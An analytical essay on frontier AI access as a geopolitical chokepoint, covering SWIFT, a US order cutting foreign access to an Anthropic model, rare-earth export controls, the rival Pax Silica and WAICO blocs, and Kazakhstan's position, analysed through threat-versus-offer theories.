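*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why only some countries can cut off others' access. International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks.

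A frontier model that foreigners use over the internet could serve as this kind of hub. The June order showed the chokepoint effect. Some panopticon effect is also possible, because the supplier's computers receive every request. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and it has promised to notify the government of significant patterns of misuse. This falls far short of letting officials read foreigners' requests, but a foreign ministry might still prefer not to send its drafts to an American company.

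China controls chokepoints too. It is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths in response to American tariffs. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July after the two governments agreed a deal that included more Chinese rare earth exports. Both sides used the restrictions to win concessions, not just to protect their security.

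Using a chokepoint gives customers a reason to look for another supplier. Suppose B expects a 5 percent chance each year of a cut-off that would make it lose 40. Its expected loss is 2 a year, so it should be willing to pay up to 2 a year for a backup. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the June order a "massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that Washington would not use its leverage, in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Gomez has an interest in saying this because he sells an alternative, but his customers can calculate their expected loss for themselves.

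Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that American export controls failed to stop strong encryption from spreading in the 1990s because people could get it elsewhere. It adds that a company can refuse access to a model on its own computers much more easily than anyone can recall a program that people have already copied. Open models could weaken this control over access, depending on what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a cut-off is mostly a nuisance. If it is large and progress is fast, they expect Washington to restrict access more aggressively, and they advise other countries to find something in the supply chain that the United States needs from them.

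### Choosing a bloc

The American-led Pax Silica group had 26 signatories by November 2026. On 15 November the United States and nine other members, including Britain, India, Japan and Singapore, signed a declaration about protecting sensitive technologies and reducing "excessive dependencies". Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text, which recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". But The Standard notes that Pax Silica is not binding, so a member that lost access would have no commitment to enforce, and the June order had made no exception for allies.

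The declaration gave Singapore little protection. It signed on a Sunday, and the next day Commerce put it on the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. Later that week, Singapore's prime minister met Chinese leaders and discussed working together on AI in health care and manufacturing. Australia, which had also signed, agreed to hold talks with Beijing on AI safety.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization began with 29 founding members in July. It now has 38, and China was the first to ratify its founding agreement, according to the Italian newspaper La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Prokerala's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and a weather forecasting system for 30 countries.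 Nobody can switch off a copy of a Chinese open model that a country has already downloaded. But a country that gets its chips, training and minerals from China could come to depend on it just as heavily, and China has shown with rare earths that it is willing to use such dependence.

Kazakhstan still belongs to both groups, despite the State Department's warning to Pax Silica members. It has something to lose on either side. The Associated Press reports that the Kazakh government signed a deal this year involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley", and that Kazakh officials put direct investment from China at a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

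Suppose membership of the American group is worth 10 a year to Kazakhstan, the Chinese group 6, and both together 13, because some of the benefits overlap. If Washington makes Kazakhstan choose, it will keep the American group and lose 3. Under Nozick's test, this is a threat, because Kazakhstan now normally has both. Under Wertheimer's, it is an offer unless Kazakhstan has a claim to belong to both. Washington can also say that Kazakhstan is still 10 better off than it would be with neither. That defence would fail if Kazakhstan had already built its data centres around American chips and could not run them without American approval. It would also fail if Washington threatened to stop other countries from supplying Kazakhstan, because refusing Washington's demand could then leave Kazakhstan worse off than if neither group had ever existed.
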